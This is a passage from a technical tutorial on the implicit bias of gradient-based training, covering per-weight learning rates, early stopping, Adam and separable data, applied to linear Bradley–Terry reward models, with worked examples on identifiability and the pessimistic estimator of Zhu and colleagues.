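The last row is the shortest solution, and a run that starts at zero approaches it. The demonstration's run probably started at zero, because its initial error of 0.75 is what a learner would produce by predicting 0 for every pattern. Removing the bias, which is a redundant feature, would make the best weights unique without changing the predictions for the three patterns. The error would still stall at 0.3472 because the targets would still be inconsistent.

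### A separate rate for each weight

With consistent targets and unlimited training, the rate can still affect the solution if each weight has its own. Let αᵢ be the rate for weight i, so that each update adds αᵢ × error × xᵢ to it. Now write every weight as wᵢ = √αᵢ uᵢ. The numbers uᵢ follow the ordinary delta rule with a learning rate of 1, on features that have been multiplied by √αᵢ. The results for a common rate therefore apply to u, which ends at the exact fit nearest its start. In terms of the original weights, the learner ends at the exact fit with the smallest value of

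Σ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)² / αᵢ

where w₀ᵢ is the starting value of weight i. Movement in a weight with a high rate counts for little in this sum, so that weight does more of the moving.

Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues (2020), in *To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization*, give the corresponding formula for linearly independent patterns. If P is the matrix with the rates on its diagonal, the limit is

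w∞ = w₀ + PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹(t − Xw₀)

The solution depends only on the ratios between the learning rates, as long as all of them are small enough for training to converge. Multiplying every rate by the same number doesn't change the solution, because the number cancels.

For two cues that always occur together, with target 1 and both weights starting at zero, the formula gives final weights of α₁/(α₁ + α₂) and α₂/(α₁ + α₂). Each update changes the weights in proportion to their learning rates, so the final weights have the same ratio as the rates. If the light's rate is three times the tone's, the light's final weight is 0.75 and the tone's is 0.25.

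| Starting weights (light, tone) | Equal rates | Light's rate three times the tone's |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.8, 0) | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.95, 0.05) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (3, −1) | (2.5, −1.5) | (2.25, −1.25) |

In the third row the initial error is zero, so there is nothing to divide and the rates are irrelevant.

The first row is the Rescorla–Wagner model's account of overshadowing. When a bright light and a faint tone precede a shock together, animals usually learn less about the tone than they would if it had preceded the shock alone. The model gives the more noticeable stimulus a higher learning rate. The tone's strength would eventually reach 1 if it were trained alone, however low its rate, but it stops at 0.25 when trained with the light because the error is then zero. In certain experiments, however, presenting the light alone, without a shock,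 after the joint training increased the animals' response to the tone. The original model can't explain this, or backward blocking, because it never changes the strength of an absent stimulus.

Learning rates can also differ between examples. The Rescorla–Wagner model allows one rate for trials with a shock and another for trials without. Different rates don't affect the final weights when the targets are consistent, but they shift the compromise between targets that conflict. In the one-weight example, a rate of 0.02 for the target of 1 and 0.01 for the target of 0 makes the weight cycle near 2/3 instead of 1/2.

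Changing a feature's units affects the learned solution in the same way as changing its learning rate. Suppose a linear learner predicts the grade of a solution from its number of correct steps and its length in hundreds of words, and the only training pattern is (1, 1) with target 1. Starting from zero, the weights end at (0.5, 0.5), so a solution with one correct step and almost no words would get a grade of 0.5. If length is instead measured in tens of words, the pattern becomes (1, 10), the weights end at about (0.01, 0.1), and the same solution would get a grade of 0.01. Multiplying a feature by 10 has the same effect on the predictions as multiplying its rate by 100. Using the same rate for every weight is therefore neutral only relative to a choice of units, and the data don't determine which units are right.

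Vaswani and colleagues extend this point by allowing P to be any fixed matrix with positive eigenvalues, which can mix the weights as well as scale them. They show that for any exact fit an optimiser returns, some such matrix makes that fit the shortest solution. Saying that a training method tends towards small weights therefore means little without a definition of their size.

Some choices of P leave the solution unchanged. *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020) considers a matrix computed from the training inputs, a slightly adjusted inverse of XᵀX. This matrix speeds up the slow directions but maps the span of the patterns to itself, so training from zero still reaches the same shortest solution as plain gradient descent. Vaswani and colleagues prove a similar result for the full-matrix versions of Adagrad and Adam, two popular training methods that adapt their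 rates to past gradients. The versions in common use keep only one rate per weight to save memory, and the guarantee does not cover them because their updates leave the span.

The learning rates do not affect the solution when the patterns span the whole weight space. In the conditioned-inhibition experiment, for example, the weights approach (1, −1) for any positive rates that are small enough.

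### Rates that depend on the weights

If each weight has a fixed rate, doubling all the rates does not change the limit. This is no longer true when the rates depend on the current weights. Gunasekar and colleagues show this for natural gradient descent, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix that depends on the current weights. In one of their examples, the data are a single pattern, (1, 2), with target 1, and both weights start at 1. Each weight's rate is proportional to its current value, so small weights change slowly.

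With very small steps, the second weight always equals the square of the first, because its logarithm changes twice as fast. Training therefore ends at (0.5, 0.25), the only positive exact fit of that form. With η = 0.2, training ends after a single large step. The initial prediction is 3, so the error is −2, and the first weight changes by 0.2 × (−2) × 1 = −0.4 and the second by 0.2 × (−2) × 2 = −0.8. The resulting weights, (0.6, 0.2), also fit the training data exactly. The two runs differ only in step size, yet for the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 0.5 and the second 0.6.

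### Stopping before the end

When features are nearly collinear, a run may stop long before it reaches the solution. Each batch update multiplies the remaining distance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate, so a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵏ of the starting distance remains after k updates. If ηλ is small, this fraction is close to e^(−ηλk). The learning rate and the number of updates then matter only through their product, so halving the rate has the same effect as stopping after half the updates.

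Take the patterns (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) with targets 1 and 0.9. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both. The eigenvalues are 3.61 along (1, 1) and 0.01 along (1, −1), so the data say a great deal about the sum of the weights and very little about their difference. From a start at zero, batch training gives these weights:

| Learning rate | After 100 passes | After 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.70, 0.30) |
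| 0.25 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.96, 0.04) |
| 0.5 | (0.70, 0.30) | (1.00, 0.00) |

All six runs predict both targets to within 0.05 and get the sum of the weights correct to two decimal places. However, the division of that sum between the two features is still moving away from the equal split that exactly collinear features would produce. A learning rate of 0.5 for 100 passes gives the same result as a rate of 0.05 for 1,000 passes, as expected from the product rule.

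The starting weights matter for just as long. A run that starts at (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) is at (0.22, 0.78) after 100 passes with η = 0.25. It misses each target by less than 0.08, but it attributes most of the outcome to the second feature, which has zero weight in the solution. Someone comparing only the training errors of the two runs would see little reason to continue training. At this learning rate, the gap between the two runs takes 277 passes to halve.

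Raising the learning rate reduces the number of passes that the slowest direction needs, but the rate cannot exceed 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue. The number of passes therefore depends on the ratio of the largest to the smallest positive eigenvalue, which is 361 in this example.

The MATLAB demonstration provides a check on the arithmetic. Its table of data, with the bias included, has two positive eigenvalues, about 93.3 and 0.71. With a learning rate of 1/93.3, each pass should multiply the distance in the slow direction by 0.9924 and the squared error above its minimum by the square of that, or 0.467 every 50 passes. The printed errors, minus the minimum of 0.3472, shrink by almost exactly this factor from one line to the next. After 500 passes, about 2% of the starting distance remained, so the program returned 0.897 for the first pattern instead of the best prediction, 0.917.

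Many training runs lower the learning rate to zero on a schedule the developer sets in advance, which can make an unfinished run look as if it has converged. In the example with eigenvalues 3.61 and 0.01, suppose the rate falls linearly from 0.25 to zero over 1,000 passes. The rates sum to about 125, so roughly e^(−1.25), or 29%, of the starting distance in the slow direction remains. The weights stop near (0.86, 0.14) because the rate has reached zero, and a longer schedule would have taken them closer to (1, 0).

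Longer training does not always improve the result, though. Suppose an annotator's error raises the second target from 0.9 to 1. The exact solution moves from (1, 0) to about (0.53, 0.53), almost entirely along the slow direction. Training fits noise and real information at the same rate in that direction, so longer training fits more of both. After 100 passes with η = 0.25, the weights have moved 22% of the way along that direction from their starting position to the new solution.

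## How the same indeterminacy arises in a Bradley–Terry reward model

A reward model is trained to minimize the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula gives to each recorded choice, rather than squared error. The gradient of this loss still has the same form as the delta rule, and training leaves the weights unchanged along the same directions.

### The gradient of the preference loss

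Suppose the developer freezes the network, so that each response has fixed features φ and the reward is r = w·φ. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) make this assumption in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, taking φ from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They note that training could also change the features in OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human rankings.

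For one comparison, let z be the difference vector and σ the logistic function. The loss is −ln σ(w·z). The derivative of ln σ(s) is 1 − σ(s), and the derivative of w·z with respect to the weights is z, so a gradient step is

w ← w + η(1 − σ(w·z))z

Each part of this has a counterpart in the delta rule:

| | Delta rule | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | pattern x | difference vector z |
| Target | t, any number | 1, because the annotator did make this choice |
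| Prediction | w·x | σ(w·z), the predicted probability of the choice |
| Error | t − w·x, which can be positive, negative or zero | 1 − σ(w·z), always between 0 and 1 |
| Step | along x, in either direction | along z, always forwards |

If another annotator makes the opposite choice on the same pair, z changes sign and the step reverses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, trace this model to a 1973 paper by Springall and point out that with a linear reward the problem is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two sets of features.

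The size of a step depends on the length of z as well as on the error. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) study this in *When Distance Distracts*, using RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs for testing reward models. Among pairs with nearly the same error, the gradient grew with the distance between the two responses' features. Pairs that test reasoning, where a correct solution and a subtly wrong one can look almost identical, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Xie and colleagues treat this dependence on distance as a flaw of the Bradley–Terry loss. The delta rule has it too, because its steps are proportional to the length of x. Xie and colleagues propose giving more weight to pairs whose responses are close together. With fixed features, this changes how quickly the learner moves in each direction but adds no new directions, because each pair's update is still a multiple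 of its z.

### What the comparisons leave untouched

As with the delta rule, every weight update lies in the span of the inputs, which here are the difference vectors. Training therefore does not change the component of the starting weights orthogonal to that span, whatever the annotators chose.

A reward head with 4,096 inputs and fewer than 4,096 comparisons must have weight directions that the data do not constrain. Counting the pairs in rankings overstates the number of independent comparisons. A ranking of four responses gives six difference vectors, but only three can be independent, because the other three are sums or differences of those. A thousand such rankings give 6,000 pairs and at most 3,000 independent difference vectors.

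The head's bias, if it has one, also stays at its starting value. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a constant added to both cancels.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a more drastic example. An implicit reward model has no separate head and scores a response by the probability that the language model assigns to it. The paper analyses a simplified case in which responses are single tokens (words or word pieces) and training changes only a table with one row of weights per token. If a token never appears as a response in the training data, the gradient for its row is zero. An explicit reward model can still learn about such a token because its head uses features shared across responses.

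A weight can also stay at its initial value for a reason unrelated to the null space. *ENCORE* (2025) studies rewards that combine scores for several safety rules, with one weight per rule. If a rule's score differs between responses but has no relation to the annotators' choices, the expected gradient for its weight is about zero, and the paper concludes that the weight does not change. This is true if the weight starts at zero. If it starts positive, the irrelevant score makes some predictions too confident and others not confident enough, and the resulting errors pull the weight back towards zero, so the data do determine this weight.

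### Length and accuracy

Suppose a reward has two features, length and accuracy. In every training pair, one response has one more unit of each feature than the other, so the feature difference is (1, 1). Annotators choose the response with the higher values 80% of the time.

Let s be the sum of the two weights, which is also the predicted difference in reward. Four in five comparisons raise both weights by η(1 − σ(s)), and the rest lower both by ησ(s). The average change is η(0.8 − σ(s)), which is zero when σ(s) = 0.8, or s = ln 4 ≈ 1.386. As with the pattern (1, 1) under the delta rule, the difference between the weights never changes.

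| Starting weights (length, accuracy) | Final weights | Probability for the longer, more accurate response | Probability for a longer, less accurate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.69, 0.69) | 80% | 50% |
| (1.5, 0) | (1.44, −0.06) | 80% | 82% |
| (0, 1.5) | (−0.06, 1.44) | 80% | 18% |

The last column shows each run's prediction for a new pair in which one response is a unit longer and a unit less accurate. The pair's difference vector, (1, −1), is orthogonal to every difference vector in the training data, so the prediction depends only on the run's starting point. All three runs have the same training loss, 0.500 per comparison, and they would also have the same loss on any number of held-out comparisons collected in the same way.

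The final weights in the table assume batch training. When annotators disagree, which is the counterpart of inconsistent targets, the weights never settle if the learner updates after each comparison at a constant rate. At s = ln 4 with η = 0.1, each comparison that matches the majority preference adds 0.02 to both weights, and each one that contradicts it subtracts 0.08. These updates change the sum of the weights but leave the gap between them at exactly 0, 1.5 or −1.5.

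### Data that some weights rank perfectly

Suppose that the longer and more accurate response wins every time. Any weights with a positive sum rank all the training pairs correctly, and doubling them makes every recorded choice more probable. As the weights scale up, the loss falls towards zero but never reaches it, so no finite weights minimize it.

Data are separable if some weight vector w gives a positive score w·z to every difference vector z. Scaling up such a w always lowers the Bradley–Terry loss, so no finite weights minimize it. Squared error behaves differently because it penalizes a prediction of 6 when the target is 5. In the example, starting from (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the sum of the weights is about 2.9 after 100 steps, 7.6 after 10,000 and 12.2 after a million. Each hundredfold increase in the number of steps adds about 4.6.

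Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights in such a run grow without limit, while their direction tends to the maximum-margin separator. This is the direction with the largest margin, where the margin of a weight vector is its smallest score on any training pair divided by the vector's length. The result holds from any starting point and for any constant learning rate below a stability bound. For the logistic loss, that bound is 8 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the data, four times the bound for squared error, because the slope of the logistic function never exceeds 1/4.

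When a pair's score is large, its error 1 − σ(w·z) is close to e^(−w·z), so a pair whose score is higher by 2 moves the weights about a seventh as much. As the scores grow, the pairs with the lowest scores, called support vectors, cause nearly all the change in the weights. The weights become a sum of these vectors with positive coefficients, which is the condition that characterises the maximum-margin separator.

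If the data are separable, the scale of the reward depends on how long the model is trained. Suppose annotators would split 80–20 on a pair, but only one of them labels it. As training continues, the predicted probability of that annotator's choice climbs towards 100%, because the data don't show the 80–20 split.

### What the start and the learning rate still decide

Soudry and colleagues emphasise that the limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting weights, unlike the least squares solution. But a developer uses the weights reached when training stops, and those do depend on the starting weights. In the example where the longer and more accurate response always wins, starting at (1.5, 0) gives weights of about (6.85, 5.35) after a million steps, and starting at (0, 1.5) gives (5.35, 6.85). Both are turning towards the direction (1, 1). However long training continues, though, the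 gap between the weights stays at 1.5 in the first run and −1.5 in the second, so a response that is one unit longer and one unit less accurate has an 82% probability of winning in the first run and 18% in the second.

For most other comparisons, the initial weights lose their influence, but very slowly. For example, if one response is one unit longer and 0.9 units less accurate than another, the difference vector has a small component along (1, 1), so the longer response eventually gets the higher reward from any initial weights. Starting from (0, 1.5) with η = 0.1, this takes about 12 trillion steps.

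Soudry and colleagues give a formula for the weights after a large number of steps t:

w(t) ≈ ŵ ln t + w̃

Here ŵ points along the maximum-margin separator, scaled so that its score on each support vector is 1, and w̃ is a remainder that stays bounded for almost all data sets. If the support vectors span the same space as the full set of difference vectors, w̃ has two parts. The part outside the span is the same as in the starting weights. The data and the learning rate determine the part inside the span, and η and t affect the score of each support vector only through their product. Doubling either the learning rate or the number of steps therefore adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to each of those scores. So at a finite stopping time, the learning rate affects the scale of the learned part of the weights, and therefore the relative size of the part retained from the starting weights.

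The initial weights can affect the learned weights even where there is no null space, if the support vectors do not span the rest of the data. Suppose there are two kinds of pair, with difference vectors (1, 1) and (3, 1), and the longer response always wins. These vectors span the plane, so squared error would determine both weights. But the maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), and only the first kind of pair is a support vector. Only the second kind changes the difference between the two weights, and its errors shrink so fast that the sum of its updates is finite.

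With very small steps, the length weight minus the accuracy weight ends at about 0.50 when training starts from (0, 0), 1.55 when it starts from (1.5, 0) and −1.03 when it starts from (0, 1.5). The corresponding probabilities that a longer, less accurate response is preferred are about 62%, 82% and 26%. Training has narrowed the disagreement between the runs but will never remove it.

This is hard to detect from the training loss, which falls in proportion to 1/t, whereas the direction of the weights approaches its limit only in proportion to 1/ln t. The held-out loss can even be misleading. If the maximum-margin separator misranks a single held-out pair, the growing weights keep increasing the loss on that pair, and the held-out loss eventually rises even if accuracy improves. Soudry and colleagues observed this in an image classifier, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between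 the 50th and the 4,000th pass while its error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. A developer who stops training a reward model when the held-out loss starts to rise may therefore be stopping early, when the weights still depend more on their initial values.

### Adam reaches a different direction

Many developers train with Adam instead of plain gradient descent. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients and of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, after adding a small constant ε to the root. The size of the gradient largely cancels, so every weight moves at roughly the same speed.

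If the preferred response in every training pair is three units longer and one unit more accurate, the difference vector is always (3, 1). Starting from zero, gradient descent keeps the length and accuracy weights in the ratio 3 to 1, while Adam, if ε is negligible, takes equal steps in both and keeps them equal. The two models then disagree about a new response that is one unit longer and two units less accurate than its alternative. Up to scale, its score difference is 3 − 2 = 1 under gradient descent and 1 − 2 = −1 under Adam. Both models rank every training pair correctly, and further training moves their predicted probabilities for the new pair further apart.

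The rule that the null-space component of the weights keeps its starting value also fails under Adam. The null space here is the line along (1, −3). Equal steps in both weights are not orthogonal to this line, so they change that component and preserve the difference between the two weights instead. Adam is guaranteed to leave a weight at its starting value only if the corresponding feature is zero in every difference vector, because the weight's gradient is then always zero.

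Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) prove the general result in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*. They set Adam's ε to zero, use all the data at every step, and let the learning rate fall to zero while its sum grows without limit. Adam then maximises the smallest score divided by the largest absolute weight, rather than by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, the shortfall in the margin shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4), compared with only 1/ln t for gradient descent.

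In practice ε is usually set to 10⁻⁸, not zero. Earlier theory showed that with any positive ε Adam ends up at the same Euclidean maximum margin as gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε and their size stops cancelling out of the update. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) reconcile the two results in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*. For a learning rate that falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps begin to resemble those of gradient descent after a number of iterations proportional to (ln 1/ε)². But by then the weights are already long and point close to the direction Adam converges to when ε is zero, and the number of steps needed to turn them grows as a power of 1/ε. With the default, (ln 1/ε)² is about 340 and 1/ε is 100 million. These are scaling laws with unknown constants, not step counts, but they suggest that few runs will get as far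 as the Euclidean solution. Soudry and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since Adam had not reached that solution after two million passes through a small data set with one feature stretched twentyfold.

Batch size also matters. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, taking one example at a time, converges to the Euclidean maximum margin. Reward models are usually trained on small batches, which lie between single examples and the full data set, so neither theorem determines exactly which direction such a run will converge to. Adagrad is even less predictable, since Gunasekar and colleagues show that its limiting direction can depend on the starting weights and the step size.

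### The condition for one finite solution

A preference loss has exactly one finite optimum if the difference vectors span the weight space and the data are not even weakly separable. Together, these conditions mean that every nonzero direction misranks at least one training pair. If the vectors don't span the space, a direction in the null space misranks no pairs because it gives every pair a score difference of zero. If the data are weakly separable, the separating direction also misranks no pairs. If every nonzero direction misranks some pair, the loss rises without limit along every ray from the origin, so it has a minimum, and the spanning vectors make that minimum unique.

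Silvapulle (1981) and Albert and Anderson (1984) established conditions of this kind for logistic regression. *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) states their criterion as overlap, meaning that any nonzero weights must classify at least one data point correctly and at least one incorrectly. *A Picture's Worth a Thousand Words* (2020) gives an equivalent condition, that the difference vectors, drawn as points, must surround the origin.

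| Do the difference vectors span the space? | Are the data separable? | Result of gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | one finite solution from every start |
| no | no | a finite solution, which depends on the start |
| yes | yes | no finite solution; the direction tends to the maximum margin |
| no | yes | the same, with the start preserved in the null space |

In the second row, the likelihood is constant in directions orthogonal to the span, so checking the span is enough to determine whether a finite optimum exists. *The Geometry of Existence and Uniqueness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2026) shows this for a wide class of models.

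The phrase "even in a weak sense" includes quasi-complete separation, which *On functional logistic regression* (2018) describes as the case where some weights misrank nothing but leave certain examples exactly on the boundary. This happens if we take the earlier pairs, with difference vector (1, 1) and an 80% win rate, and add a few pairs in which the responses are equally accurate and the longer one always wins. The vectors now span the plane, and annotators disagree about many of the pairs, but the direction (1, −1) gives the old pairs a score of zero and the new ones a positive score. The weight on length therefore grows without limit, the weight on accuracy falls without limit, and their sum settles at ln 4. The model eventually assigns a probability near 1 to a longer, less accurate response being better. If the shorter response had won in one new pair in ten, training would have led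 to the weights (2.20, −0.81) from every starting point.

Zhu and colleagues make the weights identifiable by assuming that the true weights sum to zero and have a bounded norm. The bound rules out infinite weights. The zero-sum assumption is harmless if each response has its own indicator feature, because adding a constant to every weight then changes no comparison. But in the length-and-accuracy example, it would force the model to predict 50% for a choice that annotators make 80% of the time.

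When a reward head has thousands of inputs, its preference data are often separable. If the difference vectors are linearly independent, some weights give every one of them a score of 1, so a head with 4,096 inputs and fewer than 4,096 independent comparisons always falls in the last row of the table. Somewhat larger data sets are often separable too. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 implies that 8,192 comparisons whose difference vectors are in general position (any 4,096 of them are independent) are separable half the time, even if annotators decide every comparison by tossing a coin.

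If annotators judged the same pair more than once and disagreed, their judgments would break the separation. But Sun and colleagues point out that in reward modelling, a response is typically compared with just one other, and only once. They contrast this with public chatbot rankings, where more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models.

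## Which reward differences a set of comparisons determines

Comparisons that leave some weights undetermined can still determine the reward difference between the two responses in many pairs, including pairs no annotator has seen. Let u be the difference vector of a new pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the data determine the pair's reward difference w·u if and only if u lies in the span of the difference vectors in the data.

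If u lies in the span, then u = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … for some training vectors zᵢ, so w·u = c₁(w·z₁) + c₂(w·z₂) + …. The choice probabilities determine every term, because w·zᵢ is the log-odds of the choice. If u lies outside the span, it has a nonzero part v in the null space, and adding a multiple of v to the weights can give the new pair any reward difference without changing the fit.

In the earlier length-and-accuracy example, every training pair differed by (1, 1) and the fitted reward difference was ln 4. For a new pair that differs by (3, 3), the reward difference must be 3 ln 4, or about 4.16, which gives odds of 64 to 1. For a pair that differs by (1, −1), any reward difference is consistent with the training data. This is also true for (3, 1), even though most of that vector lies in the span of the training differences, because the part outside the span can contribute any amount.

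The test assumes the choice probabilities are known, but a developer has only estimates, which can be far more precise in some directions than in others.

### Separate responses without features

In the simplest case, responses share no features and each has its own reward. The difference vector for A against B has 1 in A's place, −1 in B's place and 0 elsewhere. The data form a graph, with a node for each response and an edge between any two that annotators compared. The difference vector for two responses lies in the span of the compared pairs' vectors exactly when a path connects the two responses, because adding the vectors along the path cancels every response in between.

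Suppose annotators compare four responses, but only A with B and C with D. They choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 88% of the time, so A's reward is 1 above B's and C's is 2 above D's. The rewards (1, 0, 2, 0) for A, B, C and D fit these choices, and so do (101, 100, 2, 0). C's reward is higher than A's in the first set but much lower in the second. If annotators also compare B with C and split evenly, B and C must have equal rewards, which leaves only (3, 2, 2, 0) plus any constant added to all four. These rewards imply that annotators would choose A over D 95% of the time, although they never compared the two.

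In 1957, Lester Ford published the exact condition under which recorded choices have only one best-fitting set of rewards, up to a constant added to all of them. For every division of the responses into two groups, some response in each group must have beaten some response in the other. Equivalently, a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison must be strongly connected, meaning that a path along the arrows leads from any response to any other.

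Ford's condition can fail in two ways. If the data contain only A–B and C–D comparisons, the relative level of the two groups is arbitrary. If B and C are also compared once and B wins, the fit keeps improving as the rewards of A and B rise further above those of C and D, so no finite solution exists. The condition therefore rules out both a null space beyond the shared constant and separable data. Repeating the B–C comparison enough times will produce a win for C if annotators sometimes prefer it, but repeating the A–B and C–D comparisons will never connect the two groups.

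Typical reward-model data fall far short of this condition. Connecting N responses in a single graph takes at least N − 1 comparisons. Sun and colleagues note that estimating N separate scores from randomly chosen pairs takes on the order of N log N comparisons, while a preference dataset with N responses often has only N/2.

### Features that link separate pairs

Shared features can connect pairs that have no response in common. Suppose the features are the number of correct steps and the length in hundreds of words. A has features (2, 1) and B has (1, 1), so they differ by (1, 0). C has (4, 3) and D has (4, 1), so they differ by (0, 2). If annotators choose A over B 73% of the time and C over D 62% of the time, the weights are about 1 and 0.25. The difference between A and C is (−2, −2), which lies in the span of the two compared differences, so A has about an 8% chance of beating C.

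The link depends on the assumption that reward is linear in these features. If annotators value a second correct step less than a first, the 8% is wrong, and we couldn't detect the error from the A–B and C–D choices.

A model also has to infer the sizes of reward differences from features that comparisons share. A single choice shows which response the annotator preferred but not how strongly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) points out that with ordinary choice data, a model can learn preference strength only by generalising between comparisons. For a pair with one label, the model infers the reward difference from other pairs whose vectors overlap with that pair's own.

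### An error bound with blind directions

Zhu and colleagues turn the span test into a question of degree. Their main tool is the covariance matrix of the n difference vectors:

Σ = (1/n)(z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)

For any weight direction v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·zᵢ)² over the training pairs. Its square root, written ‖v‖_Σ, measures how much adding v to the weights would change the predictions for those pairs. It is a seminorm, meaning that it behaves like a length but can be zero for a nonzero vector. Here it is zero exactly when v is in the null space of Σ.

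Let w* now stand for the true weights and ŵ for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. With d weights, and apart from a failure probability δ, the bound is

‖ŵ − w*‖_Σ ≤ C √((d + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²n))

where C is a constant and γ is the smallest slope the logistic function can have, given a limit on the rewards. If no two rewards can differ by more than 3, γ is about 0.045. If they can differ by 10, it is about 0.000045 and the bound is much weaker, because choices on which nearly everyone agrees carry little information about the size of the difference.

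The proof compares the curvature of the loss near the true weights with its slope there. Along a direction v, the curvature is at least γvᵀΣv, which keeps the estimate near the true weights. Randomness in the annotators' choices creates a slope that moves the estimate away, but this slope shrinks as 1/√n. In a null direction, both the curvature and the slope are zero, so the estimate can be anywhere along it.

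For the pairs that all differ by (1, 1), the seminorm of an error (e₁, e₂) is |e₁ + e₂|. The weights (0.69, 0.69) and (100.69, −99.31) are therefore at distance zero from each other, so the bound holds for both or for neither. The bound limits the typical error in the reward differences of the training pairs.

Zhu and colleagues also prove a version that replaces Σ with Σ + λI for a small positive λ. This turns the seminorm into a norm, but it adds a term λB² under the square root, where B is the largest length they allow the weights to have. For an error in the null space, λ then appears on both sides, so the bound still allows an error at least proportional to B, and the limit on the weights already guarantees that much.

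For a new pair whose vector u lies in the span, the error in the reward difference is at most √(uᵀΣ⁺u) times the seminorm of the weight error, where Σ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of Σ. Suppose 99% of training pairs differ by (1, 1) and 1% by (1, 0), so the vectors span the plane. The multiplier is about 1 for a new pair that differs by (1, 1) and about 20 for one that differs by (1, −1). To guarantee the same precision for the second pair, the developer needs about 400 times as many comparisons.

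When each response has its own reward, Σ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph. It has one zero eigenvalue for each separate piece of the graph. If the graph is connected, there is only one, and assuming that the rewards sum to zero removes it. Data with only A–B and C–D comparisons give two zero eigenvalues because the graph has two pieces.

### One misleading comparison

A bound on the error over the training pairs doesn't guarantee good decisions. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a single prompt and four responses, where the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between responses 1 and 2, and one is between responses 2 and 3. The policy, or rule for selecting a response, is to pick the one with the highest fitted reward.

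| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward for large n, if 2 beats 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their many comparisons determine the second weight well. Responses 2 and 3 differ only in the first feature, and they are compared only once, so the first weight depends on a single choice. Response 3 has a reward higher by 1, but an annotator chooses response 2 with probability 27%. If that happens, the likelihood keeps rising with the first weight, and only the limit on the length of the weight vector (2 in this example) keeps the estimate finite. The estimate is then about 1.36, although the true value is −1.

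The policy then selects response 1 instead of response 4 and loses 1 in true reward. This happens in 27% of data sets, so the expected loss is about 0.27 for large n. Zhu and colleagues use a looser count that gives 0.13, and they report a loss of at least 0.1. More comparisons of responses 1 and 2 do not reduce the expected loss.

The error bound still holds. The first weight is wrong by 2.36, but only one of the n comparisons depends on it, so with 10,000 comparisons this error contributes 0.024 to the seminorm. Zhu and colleagues simulated the example with 10 to 500 comparisons, repeating each size 100 times. The seminorm of the error shrank as the number of comparisons grew, but the policy remained poor.

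All four responses pass the span test. Their third feature is always zero, and the two kinds of comparison cover the other two features, so repeating both kinds would determine every reward difference. If 1% of the comparisons were between responses 2 and 3, the policy would eventually find response 4. The failure comes from adding data in one direction while the other still has only a single choice. This can also happen when a developer enlarges a preference dataset by collecting more of the same kind of comparison.

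### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimism. Their estimator keeps every weight vector that the error bound allows, finds the lowest value each policy could have under any of them, and selects the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For a single prompt, it gives a response a the score

ŵ·(φ(a) − b) − f √((φ(a) − b)ᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹(φ(a) − b))

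The first term is the fitted reward relative to a reference vector b, and the second is a penalty for poor coverage. The factor f is the size of the error bound, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

The reference vector b is included because comparisons determine only reward differences. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them varies only the second feature, so (1, 1) lies outside the span of the observed feature differences. If b is zero, the penalty for (1, 1) grows without limit as λ shrinks. If b = (1, 0), the penalty applies to (1, 1) − b = (0, 1), which the data cover. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting b to the most common feature vector in the data.

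In the example with four responses, let b be zero, the feature vector of response 3, and write f as c/√n. The square root in the penalty is about √n for responses 1 and 2, about 1 for response 4 and 0 for response 3, so the penalties are about c, c/√n and 0 respectively. If c is larger than 1.46, the two badly measured responses, 1 and 2, score below zero however large n is. The policy first picks response 3, which loses 0.1 in reward, and switches to response 4 once c/√n falls below 0.1. With c = 3, this takes 900 comparisons.

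In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is at most a constant times f times the coverage term for the best policy, so the data need to cover only the best policy well. Zhu and colleagues also show that, on the hardest problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

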